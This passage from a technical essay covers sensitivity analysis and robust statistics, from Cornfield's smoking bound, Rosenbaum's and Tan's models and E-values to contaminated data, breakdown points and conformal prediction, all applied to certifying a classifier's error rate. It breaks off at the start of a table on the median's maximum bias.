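Suppose smoking has no effect on cancer, but some hidden trait multiplies the risk by $r$. If a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of nonsmokers have the trait, smokers will get cancer more often by a factor of

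$$\frac{1+p_1(r-1)}{1+p_0(r-1)}\le\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The inequality holds however large $r$ is. If a trait explains the whole association, the ratio of its prevalence among smokers to its prevalence among nonsmokers must therefore be at least as large as the ratio of their cancer rates. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* states that, across the seven cohort studies in the 1964 report, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of nonsmokers. If 10% of nonsmokers had the trait, at least 108% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible.

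As Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) recount in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, Cornfield and colleagues used a hormone as their example and concluded that no factor so strongly tied to smoking could reasonably exist. That conclusion is a judgment about biology, which the data can't establish. The calculation makes the judgment easier because it only has to rule out hidden causes at least that strong, rather than all hidden causes. The calculation requires a yes-or-no trait, a yes-or-no outcome and no other covariates, conditions that later measures relax.

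### Limits on selection

Paul Rosenbaum's model, from 1987, limits how strongly a hidden factor can affect who receives a treatment. If $\pi_i$ is person $i$'s probability of treatment, any two people with the same observed covariates must satisfy

$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{\pi_i/(1-\pi_i)}{\pi_j/(1-\pi_j)}\le\Gamma .$$

At $\Gamma=1$ there is no hidden selection. At $\Gamma=2$ one person's odds of treatment may be twice the other's.

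*Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) applies this to a 1964 study that matched 36,975 male nonsmokers with similar men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day. In 122 pairs exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. If smoking had no effect, the probability that the smoker was the one who died would be at most $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. This is one half when $\Gamma=1$, which gives an expected 61 of the 122 pairs. Raising $\Gamma$ to 5.6 increases the bound to 85%, or about 104 pairs, close enough to 110 that chance could explain the difference. The conclusion that smoking had an effect therefore tolerates hidden selection up to about $\Gamma=5.6$.

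Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, compares a person's odds of treatment with the average for people who have the same covariates. Write $e(x)$ for the probability of treatment given covariates $x$, and $e(x,u)$ for the probability given the hidden factor $u$ as well. The model requires

$$\frac1\Lambda\le\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\le\Lambda .$$

If half of the people with given covariates receive the treatment, $\Lambda=2$ allows the hidden factor to move one person's probability of treatment anywhere between one third and two thirds. Two people at these extremes have odds of 0.5 and 2, so Rosenbaum's condition allows this difference only if $\Gamma$ is at least 4. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (Lin and Fogarty, 2025) uses the square root of the parameter in Tan's bound, so its value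 of 4 corresponds to $\Lambda=2$ here.

*Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) shows that Tan's condition holds exactly when, among people with the same covariates, no outcome under a given treatment is more than $\Lambda$ times as probable in one treatment group as in the other. $\Lambda$ is therefore a cap on a likelihood ratio, like the cap behind conditional value-at-risk, except that it applies separately at each value of the covariates.

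### The strength of the hidden factor

Rosenbaum's and Tan's parameters limit the hidden factor's link to treatment but not its effect on the outcome. The next two measures limit both.

Suppose a hidden factor is $a$ times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk of the outcome by $b$. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, prove that it can create a risk ratio of at most $ab/(a+b-1)$. As $b$ grows without limit this approaches $a$, which is Cornfield's bound. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, set the two associations equal and solve for the value that explains an observed risk ratio RR. The result is the E-value:

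$$E=\mathrm{RR}+\sqrt{\mathrm{RR}(\mathrm{RR}-1)} .$$

For a risk ratio of 10.8, the E-value is 21.1. A confounder with a weaker association with smoking would need a stronger one with cancer to explain away the risk ratio. For example, a trait only 12 times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk of cancer by 99.

For regression, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure both links as shares of explained variance. Their robustness value is the share $R$ that a hidden factor must explain of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome to bring the estimated effect to zero. If the estimate has $t$-statistic $t$ and $\mathrm{df}$ degrees of freedom, let $f=|t|/\sqrt{\mathrm{df}}$. The condition is $R^2/(1-R)=f^2$, so

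$$R=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right).$$

With 10,000 degrees of freedom and a $t$-statistic of 5, $R$ is 4.9%. The estimate is highly significant, yet a confounder that explains 5% of the residual variation in both the treatment and the outcome could reduce it to zero. More data of the same kind would raise $t$ but leave the true robustness value unchanged.

### When half of the outcomes are hidden

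Applying these measures to a certificate means taking selection into the test set as the treatment and the classifier's error as the outcome. The concern is a hidden factor that affects both.

Suppose the 10,000 labelled cases in the running example represent half of the population in which the classifier will be used, nobody recorded the outcomes of the other half, and everyone has the same covariates. The labelled half has a 2% error rate, so the overall rate reaches 5% if the unlabelled half has an error rate of 8%. The odds of an error are then $0.08/0.92$ in the unlabelled half and $0.02/0.98$ in the labelled half, an odds ratio of about 4.3.

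By Bayes' rule, the odds ratio is the same when computed from the probabilities of selection into the test set. In this scenario, an error had a 20% chance of being selected, compared with 52% for a correct answer. That could happen if a hospital confirms diagnoses mainly for straightforward patients.

The table gives this breaking point in each measure. As before, the last column is calculated from the exact binomial limit of 2.25% instead of the observed 2%.

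| Measure | Overall error reaches 5%, from 2% | From 2.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's $\Lambda$ | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Rosenbaum's $\Gamma$ | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| E-value for the gap between the halves | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Robustness value for the gap | 13% | 12% |

Here the E-value measures how strong a factor must be to create a fourfold difference in error rates that nobody would see, whereas in the smoking debate it measured the strength needed to explain an association that people had already observed.

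These tolerances depend on how much of the population the test set represents. If every deployment case came from outside the labelled group, an odds ratio of 2.6 would be enough to reach the 5% limit. They also depend on how far the classifier is from its limit. Lin and Fogarty observe that small treatment effects can't generally be distinguished from small hidden biases, and a certificate close to its limit has the same weakness. If the limit were 2.5%, the half-hidden certificate would fail at an odds ratio of 1.5.

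Sensitivity parameters have an advantage over an ordinary f-divergence ball when part of the shift is visible. Suppose the owner can see that 40% of the hidden cases are hard, against 10% of the labelled ones. With the earlier error rates of 1% and 11%, adjusting for this difference raises the expected overall rate to 3.5%. An ambiguity set that allows no further hidden difference gives exactly that figure. A chi-square ball large enough to include the change in mix has a radius of 0.25, and its worst-case error is 9%. Jin, Ren and Candès make the same point in general terms, with a set that lets the covariates shift by a known amount and limits only the remaining shift. The visible shift still leaves much less tolerance for hidden differences, since a remaining odds ratio of 1.7 within each kind of case now brings the overall error to 5%.

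*Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen et al., 2026) treats Rosenbaum's model, Tan's model and versions based on f-divergences as one family. Each model limits how far the hidden factor's distribution among treated people can be from its distribution among everyone with the same covariates. The sensitivity parameter sets that limit, so it acts as the radius of an ambiguity set for the hidden factor's distribution.

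### Identical records, opposite rankings

Past decisions often determine which outcomes we observe. A lender only learns whether a borrower repays if it issues the loan. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies what we can infer from such selective labels about a model's worst losses, measured by conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

In Mansouri's opening example, a quarter of the population has recorded labels, half of them 0 and half 1, and everyone has the same covariates. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so both are wrong on half of the recorded cases. If every hidden label is 0, the first model errs on 12.5% of the population and the second on 87.5%. Their average losses over the worst half of cases are 0.25 and 1. If every hidden label is 1, the ranking reverses, and no amount of further data from the same recording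 process could show which model is better.

A sensitivity parameter rules out the most extreme possibilities. Mansouri's $\Gamma$ limits the ratio of a label's odds in hidden cases to its odds in observed cases with the same covariates. With $\Gamma=2$, the share of 1s among the hidden labels in this example must lie between one third and two thirds. Both models then have a worst-half loss between 0.75 and 1, so their ranking is still undetermined.

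In the general calculation, each case has only two possible losses because its label is yes or no, and the analyst can compute both without knowing the label. The analyst finds the upper limit by giving the label with the larger loss the highest probability that $\Gamma$ allows, and the lower limit by giving it the lowest. Conditional value-at-risk also involves a search over a loss threshold, but the worst hidden labels are the same at every threshold because cutting both losses off at the same point never reverses which is larger.

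The resulting interval is sharp, meaning that for every value in it, some population matches the records, satisfies the $\Gamma$ bound and has exactly that risk. The risk is therefore only partially identified, and narrowing the interval requires new information or a stronger assumption. For the ordinary error rate of the classifier in the running example, with half of the outcomes hidden and $\Gamma=2$, the interval is 1.5% to 3.0%.

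Mansouri adds sampling error separately by widening the interval at both ends. In simulations with $\Gamma=2$, the average width of the full certificate fell from 0.614 with 1,000 cases to 0.147 with 100,000. The part due to hidden labels stayed at 0.095.

### Which hidden labels to recover

Mansouri tested the method on loans from LendingClub, an American lending company. On issued loans alone, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Estimating the risk for all 390,644 applicants in 2012 reversed two of the three pairwise rankings, even at $\Gamma=1$. That result relies on extrapolation, because 180,903 applicants had credit scores below the minimum and none of them received a loan. A limit on how far hidden outcomes may differ from observed ones means little for this group, which has no observed outcomes.

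A second experiment avoided this problem by hiding known outcomes. Mansouri took 53,367 issued loans and concealed about 55% of the repayment records in a way that depended on repayment, with a true $\Gamma$ of 3. Comparing three models over 20 repetitions gave 60 pairs to rank at the 5% tail. The intervals at $\Gamma=3$ ranked 37 pairs correctly and left 23 undecided. When Mansouri assumed no hidden selection, every pair was ranked, but 16 of the 120 rankings across the two tail levels tested were wrong. The estimated intervals at $\Gamma=3$ contained the true risk in only 11 to 14 of the 20 repetitions. Widening them for sampling variation raised this to 19 or 20, but this adjustment was empirical and had no proved guarantee.

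Recovering some hidden labels can shrink the ambiguity, and some labels shrink it much more than others. Mansouri ranks each hidden case by the range of label probabilities that $\Gamma$ allows, multiplied by how much the label would change the loss above the threshold, and divided by the cost of recovering the label. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%. Choosing the cases where the model was most uncertain removed almost none, because a forecast near 50% has about the same squared error whichever label is correct.

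The running example is similar. If the hidden half has the same mix as the labelled half and $\Gamma=2$, the possible error rates span 1.5 percentage points for hidden easy cases and 14 points for hidden hard cases. Hard cases make up a tenth of the hidden half, so recovering their labels would remove just over half of the ambiguity.

The 61% applies to a fixed model and a fixed loss threshold, and it measures only how precisely the owner knows the risk. A forecast of 50% for every borrower has no ambiguity, and its worst-case squared error was 0.25, far below the roughly 0.85 of the fitted models. However, its average error was almost twice theirs.

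### Prediction sets under hidden selection

An owner can enlarge prediction sets to allow for hidden selection. Jin, Ren and Candès developed a method for this in 2021, and Yin and colleagues independently developed an equivalent one the same year. Both groups wanted to predict how a treatment would affect one person, which is difficult because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it.

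The calibration cases are those with recorded outcomes, and the sets must cover everyone. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that a case with covariates $x$ has a recorded outcome, and $\bar e$ the share of all cases that do. Under Tan's model, the likelihood ratio between the whole population and the recorded cases lies between

$$\bar e\left(1+\frac{1-e(x)}{\Lambda\,e(x)}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \bar e\left(1+\Lambda\,\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}\right).$$

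The method sorts the calibration scores and tests each one as a candidate threshold under worst-case weights. Scores up to the candidate get the lower limit on their weight, and scores above it get the upper limit. The method then chooses the lowest candidate for which the scores up to it hold the required share of the total weight.

With half of the outcomes recorded and $\Lambda=2$, the limits are 0.75 and 1.5. To cover 90% of the population with 10,000 calibration cases, the owner uses the 9,475th score instead of the 9,001st. This is slightly more cautious than necessary, because the procedure doesn't require the worst-case weights to average 1, as real likelihood ratios must. A second procedure by Jin, Ren and Candès uses that constraint to lower the required quantile from 94.7% to 93.3%, before an allowance for sampling error. The coverage guarantees are exact if $e(x)$ is known. Otherwise,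 the guaranteed coverage falls by an amount that depends on how well the analyst estimates $e(x)$.

Jin, Ren and Candès also run the method in reverse for a single person, reporting the smallest sensitivity parameter at which the prediction interval for that person's benefit includes zero. This number works like a stability value for one prediction. In data on a programme meant to change students' beliefs about learning, 7.2% of students had a value above 2 at the 90% level, and a few had values as high as 5. If hidden selection is no stronger than 2, a student who doesn't benefit has at most a 10% chance of getting a value above 2.

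### Where a value could come from

One way to choose $\Gamma$ is from expert judgment about rates. Mansouri shows how to convert a range for the hidden rate into the smallest $\Gamma$ that contains it. If the owner of the classifier in the running example believes that the hidden half has an error rate between 1% and 6%, then $\Gamma$ must be at least 3.1, which is within the tolerance of 4.3. Most people will find it easier to say "at most 6%" than to choose an odds ratio. But that limit already determines the worst overall error, which is the average of 2% and 6%, so $\Gamma$ is useful only if the owner wants to apply it to other groups or models.

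A random sample of the hidden cases is better still. If the owner recovers 200 hidden labels at random and finds 8 errors, the exact 95% limit on the hidden error rate is 7.1%. Combining this with the 2.25% limit for the labelled half gives an overall limit of 4.7%, and both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. The certificate passes without any sensitivity parameter. The sample must be random because cases picked for convenience may also differ from the other hidden cases.

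When the owner can't recover any labels, the usual approach is benchmarking, which compares the hidden factor with measured ones. The software in *Sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, 2024) does this formally for regression by bounding a hidden factor's strength relative to the explanatory power of observed variables. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, suggest publishing the strongest associations among the measured covariates next to the E-value.

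In the running example, hard cases are four times as common in the hidden half as in the labelled half, and their error rate is 11 times that of easy cases. After adjusting for this, the hidden half has an expected error rate of 5%, and a further 1.6-fold increase would bring it to the critical 8%. The corresponding E-value is 2.6, so a factor much weaker than the one the owner already knows about could break the certificate.

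A reassuring comparison is harder to interpret than a worrying one like this. An unmeasured factor could be strong even if every measured one is weak, since people may have failed to record it because it was hard to observe. VanderWeele and Mathur add that a covariate's association with the outcome can vary between populations and depends on which other covariates the analyst adjusts for.

### The dispute over E-values

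The E-value became popular because it can be calculated from the published risk ratio alone, and critics object to it for much the same reason. A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.4 whether the researchers adjusted for fifty covariates or none, so it contains no information about hidden factors in the particular study. John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum published a critique of its limitations and misinterpretations in 2019, and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued against it in 2020.

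Blum, Tan and Ioannidis also surveyed how researchers use the E-value, and VanderWeele and Mathur discuss the survey's figures. Of 87 articles that reported E-values, only 34 named a specific factor that might have been missed, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence limit. Among the articles that judged hidden confounding unlikely to matter, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the confidence limit. A value of 1 means that the confidence interval already includes the value for no effect, so no hidden factor is needed to explain the result.

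VanderWeele and Mathur accept that the E-value is misused but argue that the alternative is often worse. In a comparison group of 69 papers from the same journals, three-quarters didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They also say the E-value was never meant to stand alone. They give no cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the outcome, the exposure and what the researchers have already adjusted for. If the researchers haven't adjusted for several important factors, they say, even a large E-value gives little evidence of causation.

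*Too threatened to try*, a November 2026 study of why scientists neglect some species of rays and skates, reports an E-value of 18 for the depth at which a species lives and calls this well beyond what is plausible for any single unmeasured variable. That may be right, but several moderately strong unmeasured variables could together have the same effect as one very strong one.

The critics are right about the arithmetic, and their objection applies equally to certificates. Every number in the earlier table follows from the 2% error rate, the 5% limit and the hidden half, so none of them provides evidence about the hidden cases. VanderWeele and Mathur's reply also applies. An owner who reports a tolerance of 4.3 gives others something specific to dispute, unlike one who silently assumes the two halves are alike.

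### Less than perfect alignment

The worst case in Rosenbaum's model is extreme because it assumes that in all 122 pairs of the smoking study, the man who died had the hidden trait and his partner didn't. The genetic variants that researchers have linked to both smoking and lung cancer are much weaker, with differences of around 30% in the odds of cancer.

Lin and colleagues therefore treat the trait as random. The adversary still chooses how likely each man is to have it, but that probability must lie between 10% and 90%. In the worst case the man who died has the trait with probability 90% and his partner with probability 10%. In 81% of pairs only the man who died has it, in 1% only his partner does, and in the other 18% they are alike. The probability that the man who died was the smoker is now at most

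$$0.81\,\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}+0.01\,\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}+0.09 .$$

This reaches the critical 85% at $\Gamma=14.5$ instead of 5.6.

The increase comes from the new assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the probabilities had to lie between 16% and 84%, the expression could never exceed 84%, and no value of $\Gamma$ could explain the deaths. The data don't determine these limits, so an analyst who uses them must justify them as well as $\Gamma$.

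The tolerance in the running example changes less. It is 4.3 when selection into the test set depends directly on whether the classifier errs, and it rises to 6.5 if selection depends instead on a trait present in 90% of errors and 10% of correct answers.

Other work weakens the assumptions instead. Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, doubt that one limit can hold for a whole population, since a few people may be almost certain to smoke because of pressure from their friends. A value of $\Lambda$ large enough for them would make the analysis useless for everyone else. One response they describe is to limit an average of squared ratios, much as a chi-square ball does. Their own model keeps a moderate limit for most people and sets no limit for a stated share.

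An exempt share acts much like contamination, and even a small one matters when errors are rare. With $\Lambda=2$, the hidden half of the running example has an error rate of at most 4%, and the overall rate is at most 3%. If 4.2% of the hidden cases are exempt and all of them are errors, the overall rate reaches 5%.

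## Contaminated data and breakdown points

Robust statistics also allows for a share of cases about which the analyst assumes nothing. Peter Huber introduced the idea in 1964 for data in which most records are sound and a few could be anything. The breakdown point of a conclusion is the smallest share of bad cases that can ruin it. For the classifier in the running example, this ranges from 3% to 60%, depending on what the bad cases are and how they entered the data.

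### Adding cases and replacing them

Huber's contamination neighbourhood of $P$ consists of all mixtures

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a stated fraction and $H$ can be any distribution. An adversary who picks $H$ can add bad cases but can't choose which good ones disappear, so the sound cases in the data are still a representative sample from $P$.

A stronger adversary inspects the finished sample and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ cases of its choice with arbitrary values. If the adversary instead replaces part of the distribution before sampling, the possible distributions form a total variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$. As Blanchet and colleagues note, this ball is strictly larger than Huber's neighbourhood.

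### Maximum bias and breakdown point

Let $T(P)$ be the quantity an analyst wants to know, such as the mean or median of $P$. Its maximum bias is the furthest that contamination can move it:

$$b(\varepsilon)=\sup_H\big|T\big((1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H\big)-T(P)\big| .$$

The breakdown point is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which this becomes infinite.

A single outlier can move the mean of $n$ values arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$. The median is much harder to move. Suppose $P$ is normal and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is contamination that lies far to the right. The half of the data below the median then comes entirely from $P$, so the median sits at the $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ quantile of $P$. With 10% contamination, this is the 55.6% quantile, only 0.14 standard deviations above the true median. The bias becomes infinite at 50% contamination.

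An error rate can't become infinite, so a certificate needs a different definition of failure. For the classifier, the natural breakdown point is the smallest contaminated fraction at which the deployment error rate could reach 5%.

### Three breakdown points for one classifier

Suppose the test data are sound, but the classifier is certain to fail on a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment cases, such as images from a scanner it can't read. The deployment error rate is then $(1-\varepsilon)\times2\%+\varepsilon$, which reaches 5% at $\varepsilon=0.03/0.98\approx3.1\%$.

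Now suppose that deployment follows $P$, but someone padded the test set with easy cases that the classifier always gets right. If these make up a share $\lambda$ of the set, the true error rate is $2\%/(1-\lambda)$. It reaches 5% only at $\lambda=60\%$, when the test set consists of 6,000 easy cases and 4,000 genuine ones, 200 of which the classifier gets wrong.

An adversary who could replace test cases would need far fewer. A genuine test set of 10,000 cases with a 5% error rate has 500 errors. Replacing 300 of those errors with cases the classifier gets right leaves the 200 errors that the owner saw, so the breakdown point is 3% of the test set.

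| Kind of corruption | Breakdown point, from 2% | From 2.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failures in deployment | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Easy cases added to the test set | 60% | 55% |
| Cases replaced in the test set | 3% | 2.75% |

As before, the last column starts from the exact binomial limit. Its replacement figure applies to an adversary who acts before sampling. An adversary who sees the sample first needs to replace only about 2.6%.

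The numbers differ because adding easy cases only dilutes the errors, and lowering the error rate from 5% to 2% this way takes a test set 2.5 times as large. A replacement removes an error outright, and a case that is certain to fail in deployment adds one. In the terms of the f-divergence section, padding means that no case is more than $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as probable under $P$ as in the test data, which is the bound that defines conditional value-at-risk. Replacement gives a total variation ball.

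The owner should therefore worry less about padding than about anything that removes errors. Discarding cases can be enough to remove them. If staff drop scans with disputed diagnoses, and the classifier gets those same scans wrong, losing 3.1% of the genuine cases hides a 5% error rate.

### Correcting the past and guarding against the future

Robust optimization has to prepare for the worst because the shift is still to come. In robust statistics the corruption has already happened, so, as Blanchet and colleagues explain, the statistician can study the corrupted sample and look for a favourable repair:

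$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\ E_Q[\ell_\theta],$$

where $\mathcal R$ contains distributions that the data might have had before the corruption. They cite a result by Jiang and Xie that one such problem, with squared error and a particular set of reweightings, has the sample median as its solution.

Suppose five thermometers read 19, 20, 20, 21 and 100 degrees, and an analyst wants the single number with the smallest average squared error. That number is the mean, 36. If one reading can be dropped, the optimistic method drops the one that fits worst, the 100, and gives 20. The pessimistic method drops the one that fits best, the 21, as the worst case, and gives 39.75. The optimistic method is right if the fifth thermometer was broken, but the pessimistic method is better justified if that thermometer was next to a fire that could start again.

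Protection against later shift can make an estimate more sensitive to bad data. Xu and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Statistical Robustness in Distributionally Robust Optimization Models*, point out that work on robust optimization commonly assumes clean samples. They also cite a finding by Cont and colleagues that estimates of a plain quantile are robust to corrupted data, but estimates of conditional value-at-risk are not. Conditional value-at-risk averages the largest losses, so a single extreme error can dominate it.

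Xu and Zhang prove that, for several kinds of robust problem, corruption changes the distribution of the estimated worst-case value by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the clean and corrupted distributions. This bound is small if every record is only slightly off, but a few distant outliers can make the Wasserstein distance, and therefore the bound, arbitrarily large.

The owner of a certificate has to consider the whole range of possible error rates and certify the highest, so the optimistic repair can't be used. If 1% of the test records are junk, that repair means assuming that the classifier got all of them wrong and reporting a true error rate of 1.0%. A reading of 100 stands out among readings near 20, but a list of right and wrong answers doesn't show which errors come from junk records.

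### The range that bad data leave open

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, work out that range. Let $q$ be the observed error rate, $p$ the true one, and $\lambda$ a known upper limit on the share of bad records. In their contaminated model, whether a record is bad has nothing to do with its true value. The observed rate is then a mixture of $p$ and an unknown rate between 0 and 1, which gives

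$$\frac{q-\lambda}{1-\lambda}\ \le\ p\ \le\ \frac{q}{1-\lambda}.$$

In their corrupted model, bad records may replace any cases at all. The limits above then apply only to the sound records, and the true values behind the bad ones could be all errors or all correct. Combining the two groups gives

$$q-\lambda\ \le\ p\ \le\ q+\lambda .$$

Neither range extends below 0 or above 1, and more data of the same kind can't narrow them. With $q=2\%$ and $\lambda=1\%$, the contaminated model gives a range of 1.0% to 2.0%, as in the earlier example of junk records, and the corrupted model gives 1% to 3%.

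Horowitz and Manski applied the bounds to 1989 household incomes in the United States. Some households refused an interview or gave incomplete answers, so the Census Bureau filled in estimates for up to 12.1% of all households. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below \$30,000. The true share is between 44.8% and 58.6% for the households that answered fully, and between 39.4% and 63.6% for all households.

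The classical breakdown point of the mean is $1/n$ because, before the data are seen, a single outlier could take any value. Once the data are in hand, the contaminated model confines the true mean to a finite range, from the average of the lowest $1-\lambda$ share of values to the average of the highest $1-\lambda$ share. If the five thermometer readings were the whole distribution and $\lambda$ were 20%, the range would be 20 to 40.25.

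These bounds need a value for $\lambda$. Horowitz and Manski argue that every use of a breakdown point does too, because what matters is whether the share of bad data is above or below the breakdown point. They quote a rule of thumb from Hampel and colleagues that routine data normally contain 1–10% gross errors. By that standard, the classifier has a wide margin for padding, but its 3% tolerance for replaced cases is not reassuring.

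If the analyst doesn't know $\lambda$, more data may not help. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, observe that a sequence with 10% ones could come from a clean source that produces 10% ones, or from a source that produces only zeros, with 10% junk added. No sample size can separate the two. Similarly, the classifier's 2% could be its real error rate, or the classifier could be perfect and 2% of the test data could be junk.

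The owner needs only an upper limit on the true rate. If at most half of the test records are added junk, the observed rate is on average at least half the true rate, so the true rate is at most $2.25\%/0.5=4.5\%$. The certificate still passes, although the owner knows very little about the junk. This argument fails if an adversary could replace real records instead of only adding junk.

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) shows that a confidence interval for a normal mean must be exponentially wider when the contaminated fraction is unknown than when it is known. Even if the data happen to be clean, the width of an interval that allows for an unknown fraction shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. At that rate, halving the width obtained from 10,000 cases would take $10^{16}$ cases.

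The 50% ceiling on contamination when estimating a normal mean applies only when the contaminated values can be arbitrary. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) studies records that go missing for reasons related to their values, while every recorded value is genuine. In that model, the best interval has finite length even when most of the data are contaminated.

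### Relaxing two assumptions together

A breakdown point is calculated by relaxing one assumption while keeping the others. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, relax two at once. They plot violations of one assumption against violations of the other and mark the region where the data still support a stated conclusion. The boundary of this region is the breakdown frontier, and its slope is the rate at which one assumption must be tightened as the other is relaxed.

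For the classifier, the two assumptions could be that nobody padded the test set and that deployment contains no certain failures. The error rate stays within 5% as long as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{0.02}{1-\lambda}+\varepsilon\le0.05 .$$

| Easy cases added to the test set | Certain failures tolerated in deployment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 0% |

The first 20% of padding lowers the tolerable failure rate by 0.5 percentage points, and the last 20% lowers it by 1.7 points. An owner who checked each assumption separately could miss the combined effect. Padding of 40% and a failure rate of 2.5% are each within their own limits, but together they give an error rate of 5.75%.

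Masten and Poirier studied how being a child soldier in northern Uganda affected later wages, particularly what share of people earned more because of it. The usual estimate assumes rank invariance, meaning a person would hold the same place in the wage distribution with or without soldiering. It also assumes that who became a soldier was effectively random among people with the same recorded traits.

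Sufficiently weak conclusions about that share held even when both assumptions were violated. Some stronger conclusions held under fairly large violations of rank invariance, but not necessarily under fairly large violations of random assignment. Rank invariance doesn't affect conclusions about the average effect on wages, so the frontier for that effect is a vertical line. Masten and Poirier also put a lower confidence band on the frontier to account for sampling error.

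### Contaminated calibration data

Bad records in a calibration set can make prediction sets too small or too large. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) derives exact limits on both effects when the model predicts a number and the score is the distance between prediction and outcome.

Let $\alpha$ be the permitted miss rate and $\delta$ the contaminated share of the calibration data. The threshold falls to the $1-\alpha/(1-\delta)$ quantile of the clean scores if every contaminated score is zero, and rises to their $(1-\alpha)/(1-\delta)$ quantile if every contaminated score is huge. The latter quantile level reaches 100% at $\delta=\alpha$, where contaminated scores alone can set the threshold, so the interval can become arbitrarily long if the scores have no upper limit.

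The table works this out for a 90% target and normally distributed errors, ignoring sampling error.

| Contaminated share | Lowest coverage of clean cases | Largest increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.9% | 3% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 18% |
| 9% | 89.0% | 55% |
| 9.9% | 88.9% | 98% |
| 10% | 88.9% | unlimited |

Contamination barely lowers coverage, and the owner can restore it by aiming for a miss rate of $\alpha(1-\delta)$, a correction due to Barber and colleagues. With 5% contamination, the owner aims for 90.5% coverage instead of 90%. Zhang and colleagues prove that no smaller correction works in general. For the running classifier's 5% limit, $\alpha(1-\delta)$ falls to 2% at $\delta=60\%$, by the same calculation as for padding.

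An adversary who can replace scores does more harm to coverage. If the adversary replaces 5% of the scores, the total variation rule raises the target from 90% to 95%, as before.

In simulations with 5,000 training and 5,000 calibration cases, the change in interval length rose sharply as calibration contamination approached 10%. On data about the age of abalone, a shellfish, four more realistic kinds of contamination mostly had smaller effects than the worst case. Training contamination changed the length more gradually. It doesn't affect the coverage guarantee, which holds for any trained model if the calibration data are clean.

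Deliberate attacks exploit the same two weaknesses. In federated calibration, several hospitals might set a threshold together without pooling their records. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes how a dishonest participant can report scores of zero to cause undercoverage, or maximal scores to make the intervals useless. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) requires separate guarantees that an attacker cannot remove labels from a prediction set and cannot add them. Another defence, EnCP, splits the data into parts, trains a predictor on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a limited number of poisoned records can affect only some of the votes.

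### Outliers and small movements in the same sample

Data can contain a few badly wrong records while all the others are slightly off. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) studies an adversary who can change a share $\varepsilon$ of the sample arbitrarily and move the rest by an average distance of at most $\rho$. Lévy–Prokhorov sets instead limit how far each remaining record may move.

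They first repair the sample by filtering out cases that make its spread implausibly large. If no direction in the clean data has a standard deviation above 1, the repaired distribution differs from $P$ by at most about

$$\sqrt{k\varepsilon}+\rho+\text{sampling error}$$

in Wasserstein distance, when one looks at any $k$ dimensions of the data. With $k=1$ and 1% outliers, the first term is 0.1.

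The square root comes from outliers that look plausible. A clean distribution with a standard deviation of 1 could have 1% of its cases 10 units from the mean, so no filter can safely remove them. If they are fake, they shift the mean by $1\%\times10=0.1=\sqrt{1\%}$. Small movements add $\rho$ because nothing in the data reveals them.

Nietert and colleagues then centre a Wasserstein ball on the repaired distribution and choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss over it. If the loss depends on only $k$ combinations of the inputs, the radius needs to cover only the $k$-dimensional error, even though the ball may then miss $P$. The method combines the optimistic and pessimistic approaches, but its guarantee is for the loss under $P$, so an owner who also expects deployment to differ from $P$ has to add that shift to the radius. The theorem also requires a Lipschitz loss, so it doesn't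 apply directly to the error rate.

### Accuracy below the breakdown point

A high breakdown point means only that an estimate stays finite, or that a guarantee stays within its limit. For the median of a normal distribution, the maximum bias grows long before contamination reaches the 50% breakdown point.

| Contaminated share | Maximum bias of the median, in standard deviations |
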